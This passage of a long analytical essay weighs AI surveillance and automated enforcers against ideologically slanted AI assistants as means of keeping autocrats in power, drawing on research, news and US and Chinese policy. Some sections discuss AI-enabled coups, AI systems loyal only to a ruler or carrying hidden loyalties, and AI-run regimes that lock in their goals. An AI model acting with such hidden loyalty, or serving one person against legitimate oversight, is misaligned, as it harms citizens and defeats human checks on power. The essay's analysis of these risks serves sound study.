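The gap between pilot counties and the others had closed by 2017, perhaps because the police had already arrested most of the dissidents they could find, or because people had learned to hide from surveillance. The first explanation would mean that surveillance had succeeded, and the second that it was starting to fail. Xu says he can't tell from his data which is right.

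His results do suggest that surveillance makes repression cheaper, which would ease the shortage of resources that Gerschewski describes. But a ruler who cuts back on welfare may also create more discontented people to watch.

### Finding people after the fact

Recent cases in Russia show that the state will trace and punish even minor acts of dissent. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes the case of Sonya, a 15-year-old from Stavropol Krai. In February 2026 she wrote the name of Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, on a bus stop in a district that anti-extremism officers were monitoring. In June a court sentenced her to 70 hours of compulsory labor. Yuri, a pensioner from Astrakhan, wrote "No to War" on buildings in red marker and got three years of restricted freedom. The authorities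 identified both from surveillance footage, but either software or an officer could have recognized them.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that in 2019 the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had demonstrated alone. He took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. The court ruled in 2023 that mass facial recognition without strict legal safeguards violates the right to privacy, but by then Russia no longer recognized the court.

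A teenager with a pen could not remove Vladimir Putin from power, but punishing her is useful to the government because other people hear about it. Global Voices argues that a state has less need for constant displays of force once citizens know it can identify them later. The Russian cases show that such punishment happens, but we would need to know how many people stayed silent because of it to judge how much it protects the government.

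Chinese police also tracked people down after the November 2022 protests against COVID lockdowns. A Washington Post investigation, summarized in Biometric Update's *Surveillance states*, found that police called in people who had only been near the protests. Police may have used phone masts to list every phone in the area. Shanghai's Xuhui district bought 620 cameras to cover a street where people had protested the month before. Once police had found people, they used older methods such as strip searches, sleep deprivation and threats to their families.

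The Quint's *Protest Surveillance* cites a government statement that facial recognition identified 1,922 of the 2,619 people arrested over riots in Delhi. It also cites an investigation that found police had arrested some people on a facial match alone, including a man who then spent more than four and a half years in custody awaiting trial. Identification works best when officers check a match against other evidence, which these officers apparently did not do.

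Governments continue to invest in automated surveillance. Hong Kong's police switched on facial recognition across their cameras on 16 November 2026, and the authorities plan to expand the network from about 5,000 cameras to 60,000 by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network*.

### The arithmetic of prediction

Anastasopoulos and Lian make the best-known argument against the idea of an all-seeing police state. They accept that AI can confirm a suspect's identity, but doubt that it can pick unknown opponents out of a population of millions. Any such system gives people a risk score, and someone has to choose the threshold for treating a person as dangerous. If the threshold is low, the system flags many harmless people, and if it is high, the system misses real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration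 dilemma" and think that no improvement in AI can remove it, because threats are rare, citizens adapt and officials distort the data.

Rarity causes trouble even for a very good system. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine 1,000,000 people, of whom 10 are real threats. Suppose a test is 99% accurate both ways, so that it flags 99% of threats and clears 99% of harmless people. Then:

threats flagged = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

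harmless people flagged = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. The police can ignore the alerts, which makes the system pointless, or pursue 10,000 harmless people, which takes up their time and angers the public. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic.

The conclusion follows if the police run one test and its accuracy stays at 99%. But they could test the flagged people again, as doctors do when a screening test for a rare disease comes back positive. If each new check is also 99% accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the others, the false positives almost disappear:

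| Check | People tested | Harmless people still flagged | Threats still flagged | Share of flagged people who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000,000 | about 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| Second | about 10,000 | about 100 | 9.8 | 9% |
| Third | about 110 | about 1 | 9.7 | 91% |

The claim that better AI can't help depends on whether further checks are independent and require few resources. Independence is harder to achieve. A system that uses location data might flag a man because he lives above a bookshop that dissidents visit, and a second system that uses the same data would flag him again for the same reason. Reading his messages or asking a local officer who knows the building might clear him. If every check wrongly flags the same tenth of the 10,000 harmless people, about 1,000 will remain on the list however many checks the police run.

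AI could make the most difference by lowering the cost of checking alerts. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that human verification creates a bottleneck because alerts pile up faster than analysts can deal with them. This is a serious problem if 10,000 people per million each need a detective, but much less serious if a language model could read each person's messages and pass only a hundred cases to humans. It is not known how accurate and independent such a check would be, and some uncertainty would remain with any technology, because a person who will join a protest next month may not know it yet.

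The police can also search a smaller group than the whole population. If they start with 10,000 people who attended an illegal meeting, and the same 10 threats are among them, the 99% test flags only about 100 harmless people. Identification, which works well today, gives the police the list of who was there, so a ruler can use it to get some of the benefits of prediction.

### Does a ruler need to be precise?

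False positives are a problem for a ruler only if punishing harmless people has bad consequences for him. In the example, becoming an opponent raises a person's chance of being on the list from 1% to 99%. That is a very strong reason not to become one, even though nearly everyone on the list is harmless.

How much false positives matter to a government depends largely on the punishment. In a country of 100 million people, the same test would flag about a million harmless people. Imprisoning them all would be ruinous, but sending each a warning or banning them from travel for a week would cost the government almost nothing. A government may also care little about errors if they affect a group it already treats as suspect, as the Chinese government does with the Uyghurs.

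Xu reviews research finding that large-scale indiscriminate repression can provoke protest, damage the economy and split the elite, and that it deters people less well than targeted repression does. Citizens who see obedient neighbors lose their jobs may decide that obedience won't protect them. A ruler can probably tolerate many mistakes about whom to punish when the penalties are mild or the victims are isolated, but far fewer when he jails people from the majority whose work and taxes he needs.

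### People who hide and officials who lie

Opponents of a government change their behavior to evade surveillance. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe people in China moving from public posts to private chats and using coded language, and protesters in Hong Kong using umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras. Each time people change their behavior, a model trained on their old behavior performs worse. The police can adapt too. Documents that the Washington Post found describe cameras in one Beijing neighborhood that work even if a person is wearing a mask or sunglasses.

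Someone who leaves their phone at home and speaks only to trusted friends is hard to detect, but has trouble recruiting strangers or telling thousands of people where to meet. Surveillance can therefore protect a government by keeping opposition groups small, even if it never finds their members.

The data may also mislead the ruler. Local officials want to look competent, so Anastasopoulos and Lian expect them to suppress alerts when their superiors demand stability and exaggerate threats when their superiors demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems have reason to overstate how well those systems work.

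Eddie Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* gives evidence that where repression is severe, people censor themselves, so their posts contain less information for an AI system to learn from. Yang tested this with an experiment and data on Chinese censorship, according to the abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression, and its accuracy fell further during crises, when people said what they really thought. More data did not easily fix the problem.

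This weakness is important because a ruler most needs the system to work during a crisis. But Yang also found that material from free countries can make AI better at censoring, and today's language models learn from huge amounts of it. His results also concern text, and it is easier for a frightened person to write something insincere than to change the face a camera sees.

### When crowds come out anyway

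Anastasopoulos and Lian use China's pandemic controls as an example of a government relying on automated thresholds. Each person had a green, yellow or red health code on their phone, and the color could determine whether they were allowed to travel or even leave home. Errors put people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them from traveling to protest about their frozen deposits.

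Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that episodes like this made the system lose its legitimacy and helped bring people onto the streets that November, when protesters held up blank sheets of paper. The government dropped most of its controls in December, though economic strain was also a reason. This is a plausible example of automated control creating the anger it is supposed to contain.

Henan also supports the opposite conclusion. The officials did not need to predict who might protest, because the bank's customers were an obvious group to target. They penalized the customers remotely, without sending a police officer to each door. The scheme went wrong because people found out. The November protesters got a change of policy, but the police later traced and detained some of them, and the Communist Party stayed in power.

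Iran is a harder test because its protests were far larger. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven cameras to detect women who didn't cover their hair. Many women kept defying the rule, and in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to extreme violence rather than technology. The government used live ammunition and foreign militias. By their account, the death toll may exceed 30,000, though the figure remains uncertain.

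The cameras failed to prevent an uprising, perhaps because deterrence weakens as a crowd grows. If the police can arrest 1,000 people, each member of a crowd of 2,000 faces a 50% risk of arrest, but in a crowd of a million the risk is 0.1%. Identifying protesters afterwards raises this risk by letting the police make arrests over months instead of hours, but they still need officers, courts and cells for everyone they want to punish.

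We can learn less from Iran about what surveillance could do in future. The government had designed those cameras to enforce a dress code, and we don't know how much other surveillance helped it find organizers before or after the killings. The violence also didn't end the protests. In *Iran’s new AI surveillance network raises fears of crackdown as anti-regime protests gain momentum*, Vilches Arguello (2026) reports an average of about 80 demonstrations a month since a ceasefire in April. Her article, in a newspaper very critical of the Iranian government, also describes a new AI platform for gathering information about neighborhoods. The authorities run it through mosques and the Basij, a paramilitary force, so they still rely on human informants.

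In January the government's survival depended on armed men who were willing to shoot. A ruler has good reason to watch them closely, since insiders removed most of the leaders in Svolik's data. Prediction is also much easier in a small group. If 10 of 1,000 senior officers are plotting a coup, the same 99% test flags about 10 plotters and 10 loyal officers, and a ruler can dismiss all 20 and still have 980 left. The Chinese studies measure how surveillance affects ordinary citizens, so they could miss the use that protects a ruler most, which is watching insiders.

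## Which of the two decides whether a ruler can be removed?

Whether indoctrination or repression does more to protect a ruler depends partly on who removes rulers. In Svolik's data, insiders removed them far more often than crowds did. He counts any forced removal by an insider as a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. The category includes both Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and the officers' revolt that ousted Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, in 1966.

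Insiders are dangerous because dictators rarely control enough resources to govern alone. They share power with generals, party officials and business elites, and Svolik argues that these allies can restrain a dictator only by threatening to replace him. A few dictators gradually take so much power that the threat disappears. Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi did not fall to their inner circles. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army overthrew Saddam, and an uprising overthrew Qaddafi. Svolik expects few dictators to gain this much power, but machines that obeyed only the ruler could make it much easier.

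Coups may be a smaller part of the danger to autocrats than they used to be. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue that protests are toppling a growing share of autocrats and coups a shrinking one, the latter partly because Western governments' priorities changed after the Cold War. With Joseph Wright, they have since called mass protest the most significant threat to the typical authoritarian regime, according to Democracy Digest. They also found that the typical dictatorship lasted around ten years between 1946 and 2000 but has lasted nearly 25 since then. They attribute part of this increase to digital tools, although much else changed after 2000. Coups are still common, however. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* cites a dataset in which they make up more than half of about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015.

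Enforcers matter in an uprising too. Romania's army stopped shooting in 1989 and Ceauşescu fell, while Iran's government survived in January 2026 because its forces kept shooting. These cases show how much a ruler can gain from enforcers who never refuse, though two cases are too few to establish how often refusal decides the outcome.

### Machines that obey one person

The case for limiting repression first starts from rulers' dependence on human enforcers. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce. Advanced AI would let a leader replace these people with systems loyal only to him. Human reluctance to follow illegal orders would then no longer protect anyone, and a general strike would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs.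 The ruler could also replace the supporters who had helped him take power.

Militaries have good reason to avoid building such a force, but Forethought expects several pressures to push them toward it. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief can plausibly demand that military AI follow his orders. Rules for when a machine should disobey are also hard to write, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal. A war, or the fear of one, could rush the decision. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out his illegal orders.

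A ruler would need to automate only part of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. But the argument depends on AI that surpasses human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers, which Forethought described in 2025 as far beyond the technology of the time. Forethought is mainly concerned with people who seize a state, including a democratic one. An established dictator has an easier task, since he already commands the armed forces and can replace them gradually.

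Dictators have usually promoted people for loyalty over talent, because capable generals and ministers are also better at plotting against them, and their governments work badly as a result. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarizes and extends a Foreign Affairs article in which Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI offers a way out of this trade-off, by watching subordinates more closely or by doing their jobs. Some governments already hope to replace officials with AI. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Neither statement is evidence that AI can do the work.

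Officials can obstruct a ruler without openly rebelling. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) describes bureaucrats who delay, leak and refuse to cooperate as a long-standing protection for democracy, and warns that autocrats could use AI surveillance to root them out.

China's experience suggests that watching officials is less effective than replacing them. Gunitsky describes a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from over 150 state databases and flagged 8,700 officials for suspected corruption or nepotism. The officials objected, and in 2019 local governments began to withdraw the system, presumably because they still needed those officials. A ruler whose machines could do the officials' work would have had less reason to give in.

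### Rulers whom nobody tries to remove

People who would defend against indoctrination first can accept all this and reply that enforcers matter only when someone tries to remove the ruler. If slanted AI assistants persuade most citizens that he governs well, few will protest, and the police will seldom have to decide whether to obey. Voters will re-elect him, and generals who share the public's view will have less reason to plot against him.

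Persuasion also gives the opposition no obvious moment to act. After a massacre or a wave of arrests, everyone knows at once that something has changed, so people who were already unhappy know that others are angry too. A slight slant in millions of private conversations creates no such shared knowledge, and each user may take it for ordinary information.

Citizens might consent to automated repression. Someone has to pay for the machines, pass the necessary laws and decide whom they obey. Forethought describes a popular president who orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to put his directives first. Journalists protest and officials resign, but the judiciary lets him go ahead. His popularity surely helps, and an AI assistant that praised him every day could add to it. But an autocrat may not need public consent to buy the machines, and a democratic leader could deploy them during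 an emergency before the public had formed an opinion.

Research on modern dictators supports part of this argument. In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue that many rulers now survive by convincing citizens that they are competent and public-spirited, and that visible violence would spoil this image. Their data cover leaders who took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. There were more than ten political killings a year under 62% of the leaders who started in the 1980s, but under only 28% of those who started in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% of leaders who started in the 1970s to 16% of those who started in the 2000s.

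When students occupied schools in Singapore, Lee Kuan Yew, the country's longtime leader, shut off the water and electricity and told the parents that dysentery would spread. The students left. He recalled lecturing Li Peng, China's premier, on this method after the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square, which had taken place in front of the world's television cameras.

But Guriev and Treisman do not think these rulers indoctrinate people, unlike Hitler and Stalin, who tried to reshape citizens' goals and values through an official ideology. Such a ruler only needs citizens to believe that he is doing a good job. An assistant could help by giving favorable answers to questions about prices or hospitals, which is a much smaller task than converting people to a doctrine. That success would be fragile, because in their later model, *A theory of informational autocracy* (2020), citizens judge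 a leader partly by their own living standards and try to overthrow him if they conclude that he is incompetent.

Propaganda also doesn't work equally well on everyone. Gallup surveys show that highly educated people in authoritarian states tend to be more critical of the government than their compatriots, whereas in democracies they tend to be more approving. Those best able to see through the propaganda are often also best placed to stage a coup. A ruler therefore has to buy them off, censor them or frighten them, even if everyone else believes him.

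The decline in killings is also weaker evidence than it seems that rulers now depend less on repression. Guriev and Treisman note that many rulers have switched to brief detentions, house arrest and withholding travel documents, and that surveillance technology helps them find troublemakers before they act. Some return to harsher methods when they feel threatened, as Turkey's government may have done when it detained tens of thousands of people after the 2016 coup attempt. In the 2020 model, a dictator can spend money on propaganda, censorship, the elite or the police. Such a regime may rely mostly on persuasion from day to day and use force when persuasion fails.

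### An illustrative example

A simple model shows when each tool could save a ruler. The numbers are invented and do not describe any real country.

Suppose a country has 1,000,000 adults. 10% of them oppose the ruler, and 20% of those opponents come out to protest:

protesters = 1,000,000 × 10% × 20% = 20,000

The ruler has 3,000 police. 40% refuse orders, and each of the rest can contain 10 protesters:

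protesters the police can contain = 3,000 × 60% × 10 = 18,000

The ruler falls if there are more protesters than his enforcers can contain, as there are here. The table shows what happens if one thing changes, and then if every police officer refuses orders.

| Situation | Protesters | Protesters his enforcers can contain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20,000 | 18,000 | Ruler falls |
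| Opposition drops from 10% to 8% | 16,000 | 18,000 | Ruler survives |
| Protest rate drops from 20% to 16% | 16,000 | 18,000 | Ruler survives |
| Police refusal drops from 40% to 30% | 20,000 | 21,000 | Ruler survives |
| Ruler adds machines worth 300 police | 20,000 | 21,000 | Ruler survives |
| All police refuse, but machines are worth 2,100 police | 20,000 | 21,000 | Ruler survives |
| All police refuse, no machines, opposition drops to 8% | 16,000 | 0 | Ruler falls |

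Slanted AI assistants could reduce opposition, and surveillance could frighten some opponents out of protesting. Either might also make the police less likely to refuse orders. When the ruler and the opposition are evenly matched, either tool alone is enough to keep the ruler in power, so showing that one would have changed the outcome does not show that it matters more than the other.

The tools differ much more when the police refuse altogether. Machines that do the work of 2,100 police can then replace the entire force. Persuasion can't make up for the missing police, because with nobody to contain a crowd, almost any protest brings the ruler down. Even if 100 officers stayed loyal, they could contain only 1,000 people, so persuasion would have to cut opposition from 10% to 0.5%. None of the persuasion experiments found an effect close to that size.

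This result depends on two assumptions that favor repression: the ruler can obtain as many machines as he needs, and none of them ever refuses or fails. If he can afford only a few, he still needs loyal people.

In the model, the police also seem to be the most valuable audience for a slanted assistant. To close the gap of 2,000 protesters, the ruler could win over 10,000 of his 100,000 opponents, or just 200 of the 1,200 officers who would otherwise refuse. A study of how assistants affect public opinion could miss this effect on the police.

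In the model, the two tools can also be substitutes, which is the problem with measuring decisiveness noted earlier. Suppose the ruler uses persuasion to cut opposition to 8% and also adds machines that can do the work of 300 police. If he loses the machines, his police can still contain the 16,000 protesters. Without the persuasion, the police and machines together can contain the full 20,000. He falls only if he loses both. Limiting only one tool would therefore achieve nothing in this country, at least until something else weakened the ruler.

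### What the example leaves out

The model treats opposition, protest and refusal as separate, but police officers have friends and relatives among the public. If a slanted assistant lowered only opposition, to 9.5%, there would be 19,000 protesters and the ruler would still fall. If it lowered only refusal, to 36%, the police could contain 19,200 of the original 20,000 protesters, and he would still fall. If it did both, the police could contain all 19,000 protesters and he would survive. Considering either effect alone could therefore understate the power of persuasion.

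Repression can provoke opposition as well as suppress it, as in the backlash over false positives that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe. Suppose the ruler adds machines worth 300 police, but their mistakes raise opposition from 10% to 11%. There are now 22,000 protesters, and his enforcers can contain only 21,000 even with the machines, so he falls. He could buy more machines, but part of the money would go toward containing anger that the machines had caused.

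The ruler's opponents can also use AI. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that activists can use AI to organize, resist and hold their governments to account, and that autocrats now find it much harder to hide corruption. This could raise the share of people who oppose the ruler and the share who protest. The model holds both shares fixed and leaves out how a growing crowd encourages others to join.

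Unlike an uprising, a coup depends more on having the right units in the right place than on numbers. Whether automation makes a coup harder or easier depends on who commands the machines. If they obey only the ruler, a general can't order them to surround the palace or stand aside. If they obey the general, he no longer has to persuade soldiers to take part.

An election can remove a ruler without a crowd of protesters. If a leader would lose with 49% of the vote, persuading another 2% of voters keeps him in office without any arrests. Automated repression decides the outcome only if he loses and refuses to leave. Persuasion therefore deserves more weight in a democracy whose checks are weakening than in a dictatorship where elections are a formality. It can help a leader win and help him get the legislature to approve machines that would later let him ignore a defeat.

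### The engineers behind the machines

Gunitsky and Schneier raise a serious objection to the idea that machines would free a ruler from his subordinates. AI systems need engineers and data scientists to build, maintain and retrain them, and their work is too technical for the ruler to judge. A dictator who automates his police would depend on far fewer people, but he would understand less of what they did. Gunitsky and Schneier call these people "digital praetorians", after the Praetorian Guard, which was meant to protect Roman emperors but sold the empire to the highest bidder.

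The engineers could act against the ruler without rebelling openly, by changing which threats the system reports, whom it recommends for arrest and how quickly alerts reach the palace. Gunitsky imagines a repeat of the 2023 mutiny in which Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of a Russian mercenary group, marched toward Moscow. Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler might rely on software, and engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay its warnings by a few hours.

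Governments already treat technical workers as hard to replace. After IT specialists started leaving Russia in 2022, the Kremlin exempted technology firms from taxes, subsidized their workers' mortgages and deferred their military service. Even if an AI system needs only a few engineers, the government can't know in advance which ones, so it has to keep a much larger group content and in the country.

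In his own post, Gunitsky adds to the joint article that most autocracies can't build leading AI systems and will have to rent them, so many of the engineers will be foreign. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate a giant data center in Abu Dhabi that is central to the Emirates' AI plans. The US government can interrupt this kind of service. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic shut the models off for everyone until the order ended on June 30.

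Foreign engineers could also make a ruler safer. Gunitsky notes that rulers have long hired foreign guards to protect against coups. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid the company of Erik Prince, an American security contractor, half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion that could put down internal revolts. Foreigners are less likely to have relatives among the protesters or to want to rule the country. A foreign government that approves of the ruler might never use its power to switch off his systems.

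Engineers' power would be of limited help to the public. Engineers who betray a ruler might hand his machines to a rival, who could use them in the same way. A small staff is also easier to watch, as in the earlier example of 1,000 senior officers. The objection applies to indoctrination too, because a slanted assistant also needs engineers, who could leak its instructions or weaken its slant. It is therefore a reason to doubt that either tool is perfectly reliable, but it does not help decide which to limit first.

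The main reply to Gunitsky and Schneier is that a ruler's dependence on engineers may not last. They say that AI systems won't run themselves for the foreseeable future, but Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who is convinced they soon will. Forethought expects that once AI can do AI research, company leaders could replace most of their human researchers and direct the systems themselves. A ruler who could do the same would need few engineers or possibly none. He would still have to trust systems he didn't understand, and one of them might have a hidden loyalty to whoever built it.

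If AI could reach that stage, the engineers' leverage would be temporary. It would still be worth having, because a ruler who has to bargain with his engineers for ten years could fall in that time.

### How long could such a regime last?

A ruler who no longer needed engineers could set up a system that outlived him. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) ask how stable an institution could be if AI did all the work needed to sustain it. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

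One account divides rebellions into those that the regime's essential supporters start or allow, and those that can succeed even when these supporters resist. Replacing the supporters with AI systems that shared the regime's goals would eliminate the first kind. The second kind would become implausible if the regime were powerful enough compared with its population. On this account, a fully automated regime would not need popular support.

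Belief has helped hold human regimes together because people need reasons to obey. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of monarchy, which may be more stable when religion teaches people that the monarch ought to rule. An AI system could simply share the ruler's goal, so nobody would need to give it a justification. This is a strong argument that repression would matter more than indoctrination once AI could do everything, but it applies much less to a ruler who still needs people.

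Beliefs are also hard to preserve without someone to enforce them. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to stop the worship of every god except Aten, the sun disc. He built monuments to Aten and gave them names meaning that they would last forever. After his death, people gradually returned to the old gods, and many of the monuments came down. Finnveden and colleagues suggest he might have prevented this if he could have enforced stability.

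An AI-run institution could store its goals in many copies, so that it could find a damaged copy by comparing it with the rest, then repair it. The goals might still drift as the AI systems learned about the world. To guard against that, the institution could reset systems to an earlier state, test them repeatedly, or consult several of them and follow the majority. For difficult decisions, it could start a fresh copy with the original values and tell it only what it needed to know.

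Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They are especially confident about millions of years on Earth, because a regime willing to give up growth and new technology could avoid many sources of change. They are less sure about longer periods, but give at least a 20% probability that a trillion-year society is feasible. They argue that such a regime would be possible with enough effort, but don't argue that anyone is likely to build one.

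The conclusion is less relevant to most rulers because someone must first learn how to give AI systems the intended goals and keep them from pursuing others. Finnveden and colleagues think this is probably solvable for human-level AI, given enough time and investment, but they acknowledge that people may deploy such AI widely before solving it.

The institution must also start with the backing of a large majority of the world's economic and military power. A dictator whose drones controlled one country would still have foreign enemies. Hitler's regime ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war, and foreign intervention removed 16 of the leaders in Svolik's data. Outsiders can also weaken a regime without invading. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system partly because they could see that people in freer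 countries were richer and happier. A ruler who still depended on human supporters would face the same danger, even if his AI assistants told them that life was better at home.

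## Can the ideological slant of assistants be limited?

An assistant's slant can come from the training of the underlying model, which takes time and money to redo. It can also come from the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, which someone with the right access can rewrite in minutes. An autocratic government can dictate both, while in a democracy the company decides and the government can try to influence it through laws, pressure or purchasing. How far outsiders can limit the slant depends mostly on whom they would have to persuade or compel.

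### Where the government dictates the answers

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism and harmony. A national standards committee has since published a technical document on how to comply. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026) reports that this document bars all Chinese generative models from producing content that violates those values. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, refuses to answer questions about Tiananmen Square and Taiwanese independence.

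Providers have to test their models on banks of questions, including some that a model must refuse and others that it must not refuse. The second type stops providers from avoiding risk by having their models refuse to discuss China's politics and history at all. Because the models have to give acceptable answers, the rules push providers beyond censorship and toward ideological alignment.

A campaign for neutral assistants in China would have to persuade the government, which wants the slant. Chinese companies can't help much, because one that released a neutral assistant would risk losing permission to offer it.

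Russia wants something similar but is further from achieving it. Global Voices reports that new national models are supposed to be trained on Russian material and reflect "traditional values", including patriotism, service to the Fatherland and strong families. In June 2026 a deputy chairman of Sberbank, the state-controlled bank behind the GigaChat model, said it was offering countries in the Global South access to Russian models that would respect "local values". The offer might appeal to a ruler who wants an assistant that suits his doctrine. However, a Russian IT expert quoted by Global Voices thinks the models lag behind American and Chinese ones, and Global Voices doubts that Russia will supply the world's autocracies.

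A poor assistant is less effective for indoctrination because people who use assistants for work will avoid it if they can. But a government without strong AI developers can start from a good open-weight model, whose parameters are public so that anyone can run and retrain it. Many Chinese models are open-weight.

Turkey's government has tried to control an assistant it doesn't own. In July 2025 a court in Ankara ordered a block on some answers from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after it produced insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Besides censoring answers, the threat of losing a national market gives a company a reason to make its assistant more flattering to the president. If the company quietly agreed to this, users would see only a polite answer. Outsiders have more influence in this case than in China, because a foreign company's staff, customers and home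 government can object to such a deal.

### The American order on "woke AI"

The US government has tried to influence the politics of AI models through its purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump signed the *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), which requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

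Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) is the only ideology the order names as an example of a dogma that a neutral model must not favor. The order lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that make up DEI. One of its examples of the harm is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers.

The order's methods are milder than its language. It lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. It also acknowledges that the federal government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. A vendor that breaks its contract gets time to fix the problem. If it fails, it can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

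In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending, followed the order with a memo of detailed instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025). Agencies must ask vendors for their rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training and testing, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask for the system prompt, the results of the vendor's own bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. A truthful answer to that last request would reveal any changes made for foreign censors. When OMB restated the neutrality principle, it left out the words "such as DEI", though the order still contains them.

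Merve Hickok, whose organization has long campaigned for stricter rules on government AI, thinks the memo's principles are good but its enforcement is weak. Hickok (2026) points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors evaluate their own models and usually receive the complaints about them too. Agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most of the leading providers already had contracts. xAI, for instance, agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency.

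A coalition that included Hickok's organization warned OMB that Grok violated the order. The coalition cited answers in which Grok promoted the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok, which is available on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform with more than 3 million military and civilian users. Hickok's examples don't show that anyone has tried to influence soldiers' loyalty through Grok. But enforcers were the most valuable audience for a slanted assistant in the invented country described earlier, and OMB's requirements don't apply to national security systems.

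The order might also affect the assistants the public uses. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump urged all American companies at the signing to reject "Marxism" in their technology. A company could build a separate version for the government and leave its public assistant unchanged, or it might decide that a single version the president likes is cheaper and safer.

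### Who decides what is neutral?

If an assistant lists systemic racism among the reasons Black Americans are poorer on average than white Americans, an agency could call the answer ideological under the order. A later administration could write a new order that treats leaving out systemic racism as ideological. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, objects that companies must follow the agency's own definitions of truth-seeking and neutrality to win contracts, and expects this to increase censorship.

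The main difficulty with requiring neutrality by law is that someone has to define it, and the obvious candidate is the government. In a democracy whose checks are weakening, the government is also the institution most likely to misuse the definition. For example, a leader who wanted assistants to praise him could begin by declaring criticism of him biased.

Mitra and colleagues treat the American order and China's standard as similar attempts to impose an ideology on AI. They are right about the shared risk, but the two governments have very different powers. An American company can turn down federal contracts and still sell its assistant to everyone else, and it can challenge the government in court, while a Chinese company has no comparable way to avoid the standard.

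A policy statement proposed by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would extend to assistants that the government doesn't buy. Under the statement, which the FTC (2026) opened for comment in July 2026, a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's answers for ideological reasons without telling them. Ordinary errors wouldn't count. According to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the statement's example of deliberate steering is a company that trains its model to correct "historical injustices" in a factual answer. The statement would not by itself create new legal duties, but it would show how the agency plans to apply existing law on deception.

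The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* (2026) gives a narrower reading, in which the proposal covers the promises companies make and not every answer a chatbot gives. On this reading, a company that promised neutrality while steering its chatbot toward liberal views could be in trouble, and presumably so could one that steered toward conservative views. It is unclear whether the FTC would pursue both equally, because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said the final policy should advance Trump's goal of American dominance in AI.

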